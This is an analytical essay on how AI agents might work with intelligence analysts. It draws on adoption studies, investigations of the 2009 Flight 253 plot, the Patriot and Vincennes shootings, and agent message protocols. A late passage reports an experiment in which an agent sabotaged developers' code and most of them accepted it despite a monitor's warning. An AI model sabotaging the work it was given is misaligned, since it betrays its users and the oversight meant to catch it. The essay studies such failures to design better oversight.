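*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) likewise combines observation from the inside with tools that researchers and analysts developed together. It cites an earlier tool that explained its AI's decisions. Analysts made little use of it after deployment, and it did not improve their accuracy. Analysts working under time pressure, with many alerts waiting, need concise explanations that help them decide what to do.

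This result is somewhat at odds with the simulator experiments, in which seeing an agent's reasons generally helped. But those reasons were short and chosen for relevance, and analysts in a live centre can ignore a tool that slows them down. An explanation of how a model weighted fifty features of network traffic may be accurate but useless to someone deciding whether to disconnect a server.

The 2026 study also treats trust as something analysts work out over months of use, by testing outputs and seeing which prove correct. A questionnaire after an hour's session would measure something else, perhaps little more than a first impression. The process could take much longer for intelligence analysts, who may not get feedback as quickly as a security analyst who learns the same afternoon whether a login was legitimate.

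### The argument among intelligence officers

Much of the public discussion of AI agents for intelligence analysts consists of argument rather than measurement. Several officers and scholars have set out opposing views in the CIA's professional journal and on the website of the centre that publishes it. These essays are by people who know the work and are useful for seeing what each side expects to happen.

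Grunspan and colleagues make the optimistic case with a three-phase scheme. They would replace the intelligence cycle, in which collection, processing, analysis and dissemination happen in sequence, with a network in which these happen at the same time. Teams of officers and AI systems would direct themselves and make decisions within their mission without referring them to superiors. Grunspan and colleagues promise policymakers a "quantifiable advantage" but give no figures for it.

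Letting teams decide for themselves would remove some of the waiting that takes up an analyst's day, but it would also remove reviewers, who are sometimes the first people to read a draft without having worked on it. In the usual process, the specialist who objects to a sentence about the new building causes a delay but may also catch a mistake. Grunspan and colleagues treat such bottlenecks mainly as obstacles and don't say which of them provide useful checks.

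In the second phase, AI would consolidate information from many sources and "synthesize new data to fill gaps", a detail that deserves more attention than they give it. Filling a gap between two stations in a weather model is often harmless, but in intelligence the gap may be the most important finding. A factory that suddenly disappears from the reporting may have stopped work or may have begun to hide it. An analyst who receives a data set with the gap already filled has no reason to ask what happened. At the very least, the system would have to mark every value it had supplied.

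By contrast, a piece in the journal's June 2026 issue warns that generative AI differs from earlier tools because it proposes hypotheses, frames problems and writes the story that connects the evidence, which analysts used to do themselves. Its text sounds authoritative, so analysts may give it too much weight and, under time pressure, accept it uncritically. They then end up judging reasoning written by a machine. Junior analysts may also lose the exchanges with mentors that teach them to think, and everyone may drift towards the most conventional interpretation.

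The cockpit experiments and the approval tests with coding agents give good support to part of this, showing that people check less carefully when they are busy or have approved many similar items. The claim about fluency needs its own test. Researchers could give some analysts a weak argument in polished prose and others the same argument in rough notes, then see whether the polished version persuades more of them. Without such a comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of good writing from the effect of the machine usually being right.

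The remedies in the warning would also create work. Analysts would label which parts of a product came from AI and record the prompts, managers would audit judgements that went wrong, and teams would use several models to avoid converging on one answer. Comparing three models' answers takes longer than reading one, and agreement among them may mean only that they learned from similar text. Such a comparison could well be worthwhile for a judgement about an imminent attack, but few analysts could do it for every judgement.

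Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a delegation by decision-makers. On this view, an analyst who passes some of the work to an agent adds a second delegation. A minister relies on an analyst they may never meet, who in turn relies on reading done by an agent. It is therefore more useful to ask which parts of the work an analyst can hand over and still answer for than whether to delegate at all. Searching for every mention of a factory seems reasonable to hand over, but deciding that the factory no longer matters seems much less so. An agent that filters reports routinely makes decisions of the second kind.

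In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst in US naval intelligence, argues that platforms which reward fast, easily readable work can gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. This effect is unintended and rarely shows up as an immediate error. Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, worries instead in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that agencies will change too slowly. He thinks they need radical change to meet their customers' demands, and that without it they could become obsolete before they notice.

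Both men therefore warn of damage that is hard to see until late, which makes either claim hard to refute. They could both be right, since an agency might be too slow for its customers and still lose depth as it speeds up. To find out, an agency would have to follow the same analysts over time and measure more than how quickly they publish. It could record how many alternative explanations they considered, how often they opened the original reports, and how their judgements turned out a year later.

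### What secrecy keeps out of view

Few such records are public, and the method used in the bond company shows why. The researchers read people's screens and the numbers on their phones, listened to their calls and asked them in the evening what the work had been about. In an intelligence agency, nearly all of those notes would be secret. A researcher with a security clearance could still do the study, but outsiders could not check how the researcher sorted events into tasks, which heavily affects the results.

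Even where nothing is secret, being observed can change how people work. Some office workers began to say aloud what they were doing because they knew the researcher wanted to connect their activities. Saying the next step aloud rehearses it, so the study may underestimate how much trouble people have resuming a task when nobody is watching.

Interviews have a different weakness, because they depend on what people notice and how accurately they judge it. In the same study, one worker reported saving demanding tasks for the end of the day because there were fewer interruptions then. The researchers found no significant difference between the number of interruptions in the morning and in the afternoon, although people did stay on each task longer after lunch. If people can misjudge something as noticeable as an interruption, they will be worse at reporting errors they overlooked, so interviews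 with analysts will miss any agent mistakes that were never discovered.

Secrecy also affects which arguments the public can read. According to a notice in Studies in Intelligence (2026), complete issues of the CIA's journal may remain classified, and outside readers receive unclassified extracts. An article describing how an AI agent misread a particular intercept, or found something every analyst had missed, would be far more informative than general claims about AI, but far less likely to appear publicly. It is therefore difficult to say whether the extracts make AI look better or worse than it does inside the agency.

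An agency could publish how many minutes its analysts spend on a task, how many messages they receive from AI agents in a day, and how often they open a source document before approving a summary. These figures would reveal very little about intelligence sources or targets. The CIA should be able to calculate them from its logs once the AI coworkers it has announced are in use.

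## Investigations of missed warnings and failed handoffs

Governments sometimes publish details of secret work after it has gone wrong. Official investigators can read the logs, question the people involved and work out who knew what and when. Three such investigations are relevant to messages between people and machines. They concern an attempted airliner bombing in 2009, American missiles that hit friendly aircraft in 2003, and an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Only the first involved intelligence analysts, and none involved AI agents.

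### The attempted bombing of 25 December 2009

On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up a Northwest Airlines flight from Amsterdam as it approached Detroit. The bomb caught fire instead of exploding, and the crew restrained him. Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, a group based in Yemen, had organised the plot.

Five weeks earlier, his father had visited the US embassy in Abuja, Nigeria, to warn that extremists might be influencing his son, who planned to go to Yemen. The White House (2010) found in its review that the government had enough information to have potentially disrupted the plot, if analysts had connected this warning with other reports. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists 14 points of failure, which make it possible to follow the reports from agency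 to agency:

| Agency | What it had | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | The father's warning | Missed his US visa because of a misspelled name, and left it to the intelligence agencies to assess the threat |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Information that partly identified him | Did not nominate him for the terrorist database, because its policy ruled out partial identifications |
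| CIA | The father's warning and other key reports | Ran a name search too limited to find the other reports, and sent one report to other agencies only after the attack |
| FBI | Relevant reports in its own systems | Set up an analyst's computer profile wrongly, so that she could not open them |
| National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) | Access to all the relevant reports | Entered his name in a general database but did no further research |

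The NSA's information apparently included intercepted conversations in which the group's leaders discussed a Nigerian in training for an attack, according to NPR's *Despite Information Suspect Slipped Through Cracks* (2010).

Embassy officials had recommended putting Abdulmutallab on the No Fly List, but staff at CIA headquarters and in the NCTC's watchlisting office decided the evidence against him was too weak for any watchlist. They didn't believe the rules let them give extra weight to a recommendation from the field. The evidence would have been strong enough if someone had combined his father's warning with the other reports, but the watchlisting office normally processed what it received and did not look for more.

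A threshold that applies to each report separately can reject two reports that would pass together. Suppose a watchlist requires a 1% chance that someone is a threat, and the odds for an ordinary traveller are 1 in 100,000. A father's warning might multiply the odds by 200 and an intercept by 50. The warning alone raises the chance to 0.2%, and the intercept alone to 0.05%. If the two are independent, together they raise it to about 9%. An AI agent that decides message by message whether to alert an analyst has the same weakness.

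It was also unclear who should have combined the reports. Congress had created the NCTC in 2004 as the main organisation for analysing intelligence on terrorism, but the CIA's duties deliberately overlapped with it so that one agency could catch what the other missed. The White House found that no part of the system took responsibility for following this threat to the end. The NCTC told the Senate committee that "no one entity" had sole responsibility for connecting such reports. Two senators objected, in views added to the committee's report, that duplicated effort cannot replace one agency with ultimate responsibility. AI programmers in the experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues similarly left safety problems to one another.

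The two investigations disagree about whether agencies failed to share information. The White House concluded that a failure to share did not appear to have contributed. Feinstein and Bond, who led the Senate committee, said that CIA material and intercepts "never reached the proper places". They disagree partly because they considered different people. The White House meant mainly the CIA and NCTC analysts responsible for combining intelligence from all sources, who could have found the reports by searching. The committee also considered people elsewhere, such as the FBI analyst, who could not have found them that way. The White House's conclusion makes too little of the large difference between being able to find a report and receiving it.

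The White House and Senate committee reviews also disagree about who was responsible for the decision on Abdulmutallab's visa. The White House said the State Department would have revoked it only if the intelligence agencies had first put him on a watchlist. The Senate committee held that the department could and should have revoked it on its own authority.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks missiles and aircraft by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes three incidents during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery without hurting anyone. About a week later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

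The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, identified three shortfalls. The equipment that uses coded replies from aircraft to tell friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and ships largely lacked the links needed to share and match tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, the Patriot system ran mostly automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

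Patriot units fired at nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their targets were friendly. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and the batteries may have had millions of chances to observe them. An error rate of one in a million would produce two shootings in two million observations, which is the same base-rate problem as with alerts about rare items. (Ding gives the share as three in twelve because he includes the F-16 incident.)

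The rules gave Patriot no general air-defence role in this war, but allowed it to defend itself against missiles that home in on radar. The system classified the Tornado as one of these missiles. According to a British inquiry that Ding cites, the crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. Earlier tests had shown that the system could mistake aircraft for such missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or included it in operators' training.

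The F/A-18 shooting followed an attempt to add a human check. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that after the first shooting, batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, apparently so that commanders could take a second look. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion level, who wanted to prepare for a possible engagement, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready, and its missile hit the F/A-18.

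The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The order was meant to prepare the batteries, but it caused them to fire. An analyst could make a similar mistake with an agent that sends out finished reports. If the analyst put the agent on hold and then lifted the hold to look through the queue, the agent could send everything in it.

The Defense Science Board recommended more involvement and control by operators. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, is less hopeful about this remedy. He argues that people are very poor at watching a reliable system for hours and then stepping in correctly, which agrees with the experiments on complacency. With a badly trained crew, he writes, such a system is in effect fully automatic. Ding doubts that even experienced operators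 could have done much with so little time and information. He puts more of the blame on a development process in which operators tried the system only after it was too late to change the basic design. If Hawley and Ding are right, adding an approval step would accomplish little unless the person approving had the time and information to disagree.

### The Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later, the ship shot the airliner down and killed all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the airliner was climbing normally in its assigned corridor. The ship's Aegis combat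 system recorded this correctly, but the crew told the captain that a fighter was descending towards him.

The first mistake was probably to attribute another aircraft's reply to the airliner. An operator selected the airliner on his screen and requested its identification code, but for almost 90 seconds his equipment was still set to receive replies from the area around the airport, which the airliner had left. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code he saw, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. According to the investigation's timeline, he announced a "possible F-14". Within about a minute, the word "possible" had been dropped. Another crew member labelled the track "F-14" on a large display, and the ship reported an approaching F-14 to its superiors. When an officer later called out that the track might be a commercial aircraft, the captain raised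 a hand to acknowledge the warning, but nobody changed the label.

The reports that the aircraft was descending are harder to explain. Fogarty's team thought an operator might have read out the decreasing distance to the aircraft as its altitude. It also suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously fits the evidence to the attack they expect. The large displays in front of the captain could not show altitude. Ding reports that an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued years earlier for an indicator of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times.

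Later reconstructions offer another explanation, based on the track numbers that ships use to refer to aircraft. Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474, while the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking it as 4131. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the computer matched the two tracks, kept 4131 for the airliner and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet far away. The captain then asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

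Fogarty's team concluded that no such mix-up occurred on the data link between the ships. However, this finding rules out two aircraft sharing the number 4131 at the same time, not the reuse of 4474. The Department of Defense timeline lists 4474 first as the airliner and, about four minutes later, as an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots. This is good evidence that the number changed aircraft, but the evidence that the change misled the captain is weaker. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, treats it only as one possible explanation. The reused number also cannot account for everything, because the operator who most insistently reported a descent should have had the airliner's rising altitude on his own screen.

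Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. He censured the officer who had passed it to the captain without checking his own screen. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this one report had determined the captain's decision, and the defence secretary ordered the censure withdrawn. Both men worked from the same investigation. The investigators could reconstruct what many of the console operators did, but not what the captain and his main air-warfare adviser did at their own consoles, or how the captain weighed what he heard.

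### Owners, identifiers and priorities

David Carlson, the captain of Sides, correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, it had not behaved like a combat aircraft. But Carlson did not tell Vincennes, because, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he assumed that its more advanced radar gave it a better picture. In 2009, the CIA and the NCTC shared responsibility for connecting the reports, and neither connected them. In the Patriot case, exercises had repeatedly exposed the poor identification equipment, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a lasting repair.

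A misspelling kept a search from finding Abdulmutallab's visa, whereas a reused number could connect the captain's question to the wrong aircraft. Reusing a number is more dangerous in one respect, because a search then returns a plausible answer instead of nothing. An analyst who asks about "item 12" after an agent has re-sorted the list might get an accurate account of the wrong ship. Leaving the identifier out is no safer, because listeners then can't notice a mix-up, as when one operator on Vincennes reported over the voice circuit that "the contact" was losing altitude but gave no track number.

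Most of the radio warnings to Flight 655 gave a course, speed and position but not the aircraft's identification code, and the investigators found that pilots could not clearly tell which aircraft the ship meant. The airliner's crew was probably not listening to that frequency anyway.

In the December 2009 and Vincennes cases, priorities reflected someone's early guess, and they were wrong in opposite directions. In December 2009, analysts were concentrating on imminent attacks in Yemen, and the NCTC's daily threat report followed only the most serious threats. According to the two senators' additional views, no single office there examined the others. A threat that started with a low priority was unlikely to get the attention that might have raised it. On Vincennes, the most urgent-sounding message was wrong. The operator who believed that the aircraft was descending used every gap on a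 crowded voice circuit to say so, because he feared that his superiors had forgotten the aircraft during the gun battle.

A message can also reach the right people too late. Truthdig's *White House Releasing Details of Flight 253 Security Issues*, quoting the Washington Post, reports that border officials found the father's warning during a routine second check, when Abdulmutallab was already in the air.

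### Hindsight and the cases that went well

Investigations can establish that a mechanism operates in real conditions, which a laboratory experiment can't. One case is enough to prove that a misspelled name can hide a visa. But investigators start from a known outcome, so the important reports look more obvious to them than they did to analysts at the time. The Senate committee acknowledged this, and officials had told it repeatedly that the relevant reports were among thousands of others and that other threats had seemed more pressing. A set of 5,000 reports contains about 12.5 million possible pairs, but an investigator who already knows the attacker's name needs to look at only a few.

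Hindsight also affects blame. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this judgement hindsight bias and thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. His claim that the shootings were predictable deserves more trust than most such claims, because he had described the dangers of automated air defence in a 1992 paper. Ding similarly relies on a government audit that criticised Aegis testing and drew on interviews from before the airliner was shot down. Evidence from before a failure is less open to hindsight but still selective, because few people go back to warnings about systems that never failed.

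Who conducts an inquiry also affects its findings. Ding points out that military officers usually staff these inquiries and tend to avoid blaming senior procurement officials. He counted more than 70 references to the captain in the Vincennes report and none to RCA. John Brennan, the president's own counterterrorism adviser, led the White House review of the 2009 attack, although the review did criticise White House staff for not noticing the gap in responsibility.

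None of these investigations can show how often the same arrangement worked. The White House credited the same analysts and organisations with stopping many other plots, and Brennan said in remarks published by American Rhetoric that they had performed outstandingly in every other instance that year. He was defending the system, and outsiders cannot check his claim. Even if it is true, it doesn't show whether the successful cases had a clear owner or were just as confused and succeeded by luck.

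According to the Vincennes report, US ships in the area challenged 150 aircraft or other contacts by radio in the month before the shooting, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were commercial. The crew therefore had some reason to expect a military aircraft, although crews chose which contacts to challenge, so the figures leave out airliners they recognised. To find out whether unclear ownership or a lost identifier makes failure more likely, an intelligence agency would have to count how often the same faults occurred in a sample of warnings that its analysts handled correctly.

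## Designing messages, priorities and handoffs between agents and analysts

On the Vincennes, a track number was reassigned from one aircraft to another, and in 2009 nobody was responsible for combining the reports on Abdulmutallab. Better rules for messages and handoffs could prevent some failures like these. Software agents already use agreed message formats, because programs can't exchange anything without them. These formats work well between programs, but they leave out much of what an analyst needs to decide whether to stop working and read a message.

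### What the current standards include

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard way for one agent to delegate work to another. Google released it in April 2025, and version 1.0 dates from March 2026 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. The missile analyst's drafting agent might use A2A to request a vessel's history from a shipping agent, which might use MCP to search a register.

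An A2A task is always in one of nine states. Two are active (submitted and working) and four are final (completed, failed, cancelled and rejected). Two more mean the agent has stopped because it needs an answer or a login, and the last is a technical placeholder. Each status can include a message and the time it was recorded. The full list of fields in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* has none for urgency, a reply deadline or how disruptive it would be to interrupt someone.

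The Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls a request for human input an elicitation. MCP's *Elicitation* (2026) requires each request to include a message explaining why the interaction is needed and either a short form or a link. The person can accept, decline or cancel, and closing the window without choosing counts as cancelling. The data types in MCP's *v2026_07_28*, generated from the current version, include nothing on urgency or deadlines.

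| | A2A 1.0 | MCP, version of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A task is waiting for a person | "Input required" or "authentication required" | "Input required" |
| Urgency of the request | No field | No field |
| Reply deadline | No field | No field |
| Cost of interrupting | No field | No field |
| Finding all waiting tasks | An agent's tasks can be listed by state | No list; the user's software has to keep track |

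The priority and time-to-live values in the Model Context Protocol do not fill these gaps. The optional priority, from 0 to 1, describes how important a piece of data is for operating a server. The time to live belongs to *Tasks*, an extension for long-running work, and sets how long a task lasts before the server may discard it. It is not a deadline for an analyst's reply, and an unanswered question can disappear along with its task.

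The July version also lets a server prompt a person only while it is handling a request from the user's side, so nobody gets a prompt "out of nowhere", in the words of PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear*. This protects analysts less than it sounds, because someone who starts eight long searches at eight o'clock may get questions from all of them for the rest of the morning.

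Older agent languages were ahead in one respect. The FIPA message standard (2002), a successor to the 1990s language KQML, had a "reply-by" field for the latest time the sender would like an answer.

A protocol can reasonably leave out how disruptive an interruption would be, because the sender can't determine that. The analyst's own software can better estimate whether the analyst is busy, and MCP deliberately leaves the presentation of requests to that software. Leaving out deadlines is harder to justify, because often only the sending agent has that information, such as when a ship leaves port. Developers could put a deadline in A2A's free-form metadata, but that works only if everyone uses the same label. A2A also lets an agent declare an extension and require others to comply with it, which seems better for an agency that wants every agent to state a deadline. Adding a deadline field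 to MCP would affect a great deal of software. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it announced the July version.

### Deciding what is urgent

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has turned research on human-machine teams into requirements for designers. Its *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) includes a group of requirements on directing attention. A system should emphasise information according to its importance, alert people early enough to intervene, and interrupt only when appropriate.

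Few designers would disagree, but two of them could build opposite systems and both claim to interrupt when appropriate. The guide expects this and tells designers to adapt the requirements by interviewing at least three to five experienced people in each role. For the missile analyst, the result might be three classes of message:

| Class | Delivery | Who may assign it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | At once | A rule that the analyst wrote in advance |
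| Time-limited | At the next breakpoint, or sooner if the deadline requires | The agent, if it gives the deadline and a reason for it |
| Routine | In batches | Any agent |

The expected-cost rule would allow much finer distinctions, but it needs probabilities that nobody can estimate well. With three classes, the analyst can at least predict what will interrupt them and check afterwards whether it should have.

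Agents should not be free to assign messages to the top priority class. An unnecessary interruption has no consequences for the agent, and its developers are more likely to hear about a missed warning than about a wasted minute. Written rules for when to use the class, such as "fuel trucks at the launch site", prevent overuse, but analysts can only write rules for events they have thought of. As a compromise, each agent could send one warning a day outside the rules, and the analyst could mark whether it was justified. With eight agents, that adds at most eight interruptions a day. Nobody has tested this arrangement with analysts, and the limit of one a day is a guess.

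The system should also assign a priority class to each subject, not only to each message, because several weak reports can add up to a strong one. If a routine message about a factory arrives while three others about it are waiting, the system should reassess all four together. This requires agents to use the same identifier for the factory, which is hard when they read reports in several languages.

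### Timing and the number of open requests

The classes above combine three of the four ways to deliver an interruption that McFarlane compared. Warnings arrive immediately, routine items arrive on a schedule, and a mediator looks for breakpoints at which to deliver the rest. Developers took up more of an assistant's offers after finishing a piece of work than in the middle of one, so waiting for a breakpoint is probably worth the delay.

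An analyst absorbed in an image could work for 90 minutes without reaching a breakpoint that the software can detect. Every message held for a breakpoint therefore needs a latest delivery time, after which it interrupts anyway. Delivering messages in batches can also force the analyst to recall a different context for each item, so the software should group them by subject, even if that puts an older item behind a newer one.

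The total number of requests also needs a limit. One developer interviewed by Long and colleagues ran five or six agents at once and was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". A cap on open requests to the analyst would have to cover all the agents together.

For a given arrival rate, a cap on open requests limits the average wait. By Little's law, a standard result in queueing theory, the average number of open requests equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each stays open. If four requests an hour get through and no more than three may be open at once, the average wait can't exceed 3/4 of an hour, or 45 minutes. Without a cap, an analyst who receives four requests an hour and answers three will be eight behind by the end of an eight-hour day, and the wait keeps growing.

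The cap doesn't give the analyst more time. The fourth request each hour still has to be passed to a colleague, handled by a default action or returned to the agent, which might do other work first. If agents hold their questions until the cap allows them, the queue still exists but the analyst no longer sees it, so the display should also show how many requests are waiting outside the cap.

Open requests are easier to count under A2A, because software can query each agent for tasks that need input. The July redesign of tasks in the Model Context Protocol removed the equivalent list, according to the protocol's change log (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so the analyst's software has to keep its own record of open requests.

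### Duplicates and unanswered requests

Several agents may report the same thing, as drone operators who shared a fleet often did. McDermott and colleagues require systems to help people connect related requests from different agents.

The protocols deal only with repeats of the same message or request. A2A can send a notification twice, so the recipient should expect repeats. In MCP, every request within a task has a key that the server must not reuse for another request, and software can use this key to avoid showing the same question twice. If there was a mix-up over track 4474, a similar rule against reuse would have prevented it. But if two agents separately ask about the same ship, their requests have different keys, and neither protocol connects them.

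Merging agents' reports saves the analyst time but can distort the evidence. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a company supplies guidance systems, and a customs record multiplies the odds by ten, raising the chance to about 9%. If two agents report the same record and the analyst treats the reports as independent, the odds appear to rise a hundredfold and the chance to about 50%. A merged message should therefore give the number of original sources instead of the number of agents. It should also keep any disagreement, such as two agents dating the same shipment differently, because the analyst needs to know about it.

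If nobody answers a request for human input, an A2A client in the agent-building software AG2 waits indefinitely unless the developer sets a time limit. This keeps the agent from doing anything unapproved, but a search that stalls at 9 a.m. may still be stalled at 5 p.m.

For each request, the designer can choose whether the agent waits, takes a limited step or passes the question to someone else if the analyst doesn't answer. The limited step should be easy to undo, such as continuing to watch a ship. Silence should never count as approval for something irreversible, such as sending a report to another agency. One version of the MAUVE simulator did treat silence as approval, and fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

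In MCP's forms, a default is an answer that the server suggests in advance and that the user's software should fill in. This saves typing but also makes it easier to accept the agent's preference without thinking. People who approve dozens of requests in a session already check very little. For a question such as which of two companies owns a ship, the form should start empty.

Agents could also gain authority through defaults without anyone intending it. When the analyst is too busy to answer, any default that lets an agent proceed works like an approval. The system should record how often each default takes effect. If a default takes effect most of the time, the analyst should either grant that permission explicitly or withdraw the default.

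### Filtering by another agent

An analyst who works with enough agents will want another agent to sort the incoming messages. This intermediary can merge duplicates, hold routine items for the next batch and return requests that lack evidence. It makes sense once checking its work would take less time than reading and sorting the messages without it. A team can measure this by trying the intermediary for a few weeks.

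The intermediary is most likely to wrongly hold back messages that matter only in combination. A delivery of cable to a factory seems unimportant unless the analyst knows that a test stand needs that kind of cable. The intermediary may also hold back objections, because "this contradicts the draft" can look like a minor point next to a confident finding. It would be sensible to forbid it from holding back warnings that match the analyst's rules, contradictions of a current judgement, or an agent's report of its own mistake.

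The intermediary should also only delay messages, never delete them, so that someone can check a random sample. If an analyst reads 300 of the held messages and finds none that mattered, the true share is probably below 1%. That is reassuring only if few messages are held, since at 50 a day, 1% would still mean an important message held back every two days.

Responsibility for the whole product is a separate role. Naming a safety lead helped teams of agents produce safer programs, but that lead had the authority to test and change everything. An intermediary that only passes on messages could make the other agents and the analyst less careful without catching any mistakes itself.

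### What a message should contain

Agents produce far more text than anyone can read. Long and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic that a single request from a user leads to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output. At an average reading speed of 238 words a minute, that takes more than 13 minutes. A message therefore needs a fixed, short form, with the rest available behind links:

| Field | Example |
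|---|---|
| Identifier and subject | Message 417, on a cargo ship, with its registration number |
| What the agent found | The ship's registered owner changed on Tuesday |
| Evidence and source | The register entry, linked; two other agents cite the same entry |
| Confidence | The company name matches but the address doesn't; 17 of this agent's last 20 ownership findings were correct |
| Not checked | Company records in the local language |
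| Decision requested | May the agent start a search on the new owner? |
| Deadline, with the reason | 15:00, when the ship is due to leave port |
| If nobody replies | The agent keeps watching the ship and starts no new search |

The evidence field has to lead to the source itself. McDermott and colleagues require systems to let people view information sources and judge their reliability. They also want a system to show its goals, progress, difficulties and intermediate results, which they call observability. Ghumare explains that A2A instead treats the other agent as opaque, so its tools, memory and plan stay hidden. An agent from another organisation could therefore comply fully with A2A and still give the analyst no way to check its answer. An agency would have to demand the evidence as a condition of using the agent.

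The confidence field should show the agent's track record as well as its own estimate, since a language model can sound certain about anything. McDermott and colleagues also ask for past performance in specific contexts. A small sample gives an imprecise track record. Seventeen correct findings out of 20, for example, are compatible with a true rate between about 62% and 97%, and it takes months to collect enough checked cases for each kind of finding.

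The "not checked" field comes from another MITRE requirement, that a system show its user what information it did not consider. It is the only field that addresses omissions directly, but an agent can list only the gaps it detects.

McDermott and colleagues want systems to show when information was last updated, but in the convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues, that detail made people more complacent. A message should therefore explain what the information's age implies. For example, "This image is nine days old, and the trucks could have left since" is more useful to an analyst than a date alone.

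A good format still can't make someone read carefully. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that an agent had sabotaged their code. Even when a monitor warned them explicitly, 56% accepted the malicious code, and some said they "didn't dwell on" the alerts. Analysts might likewise ignore a message's warning about a doubtful source. For the few decisions with serious consequences, the form could require the analyst to choose between two readings of the source before approving. That would add a minute or two to each decision, so it would be unsuitable for routine searches.

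### Handing over a task

The best evidence that a fixed format improves handoffs comes from hospitals, where doctors pass their patients to colleagues at the end of each shift. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, introduced the I-PASS format for junior doctors on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with plans for what might go wrong, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points.

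The researchers looked for errors themselves instead of relying on staff to report them. They compared 10,740 admissions before and after the change:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm from care, per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Unpreventable harm from care, per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Spoken handoff per patient | 2.4 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

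Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while handoffs took no longer. Unpreventable harm, such as a first allergic reaction to a drug, hardly changed. This is what we would expect if communication had improved, and makes it less likely that the later patients were simply healthier.

The hospitals didn't assign doctors or wards to the new format at random, so other improvements during the same period could explain part of the fall in errors. Errors decreased significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included workshops, role-play, observation with feedback and a publicity campaign, so the study can't show how much the format would have achieved on its own. An agency that gave its analysts only a template should expect a smaller reduction.

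Later studies broadly support the result, but with weaker measures or smaller effects. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer et al., 2023) followed 32 hospitals. Major harmful events linked to handoffs fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per doctor per year, and minor ones from 17.5 to 9.3. But the doctors reported these events themselves, after training in a method they knew should reduce them. *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness in the Intensive Care Unit* (Parent et al., 2018) randomised the order in which eight intensive care units adopted a version of I-PASS. Staff were less likely to feel unprepared for a shift, but patients' stays did not become detectably shorter.

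A handoff in intelligence analysis needs other headings, because the work concerns a question instead of a patient:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Is the new building a production line, a repair hall or a decoy? |
| State of work | Image comparison finished; 14 of 22 reports read |
| Rejected hypotheses, with reasons | Repair hall: the doors are too narrow for the missile's transporter |
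| Open gaps | Nobody has rechecked the only source who visited the site |
| Named owner | The day analyst until 14:00, then the evening analyst |

If the evening analyst receives a new image showing wide doors, the recorded reason lets them reopen the repair-hall explanation at once. Without that reason, they would know only that a colleague had ruled the explanation out.

An agent can fill in these fields, but the Cipher Brief article argues that a model's account of its own reasoning is not a faithful record of why it reached a conclusion. The article proposes recording each item's source, the action the system took to find it and the decisions analysts made about it. When an agent hands off work, the list of reports it opened is therefore better evidence than its explanation of why it rejected an idea. The article also proposes preserving each judgement as the analyst first made it, so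 that nobody can soften it in hindsight.

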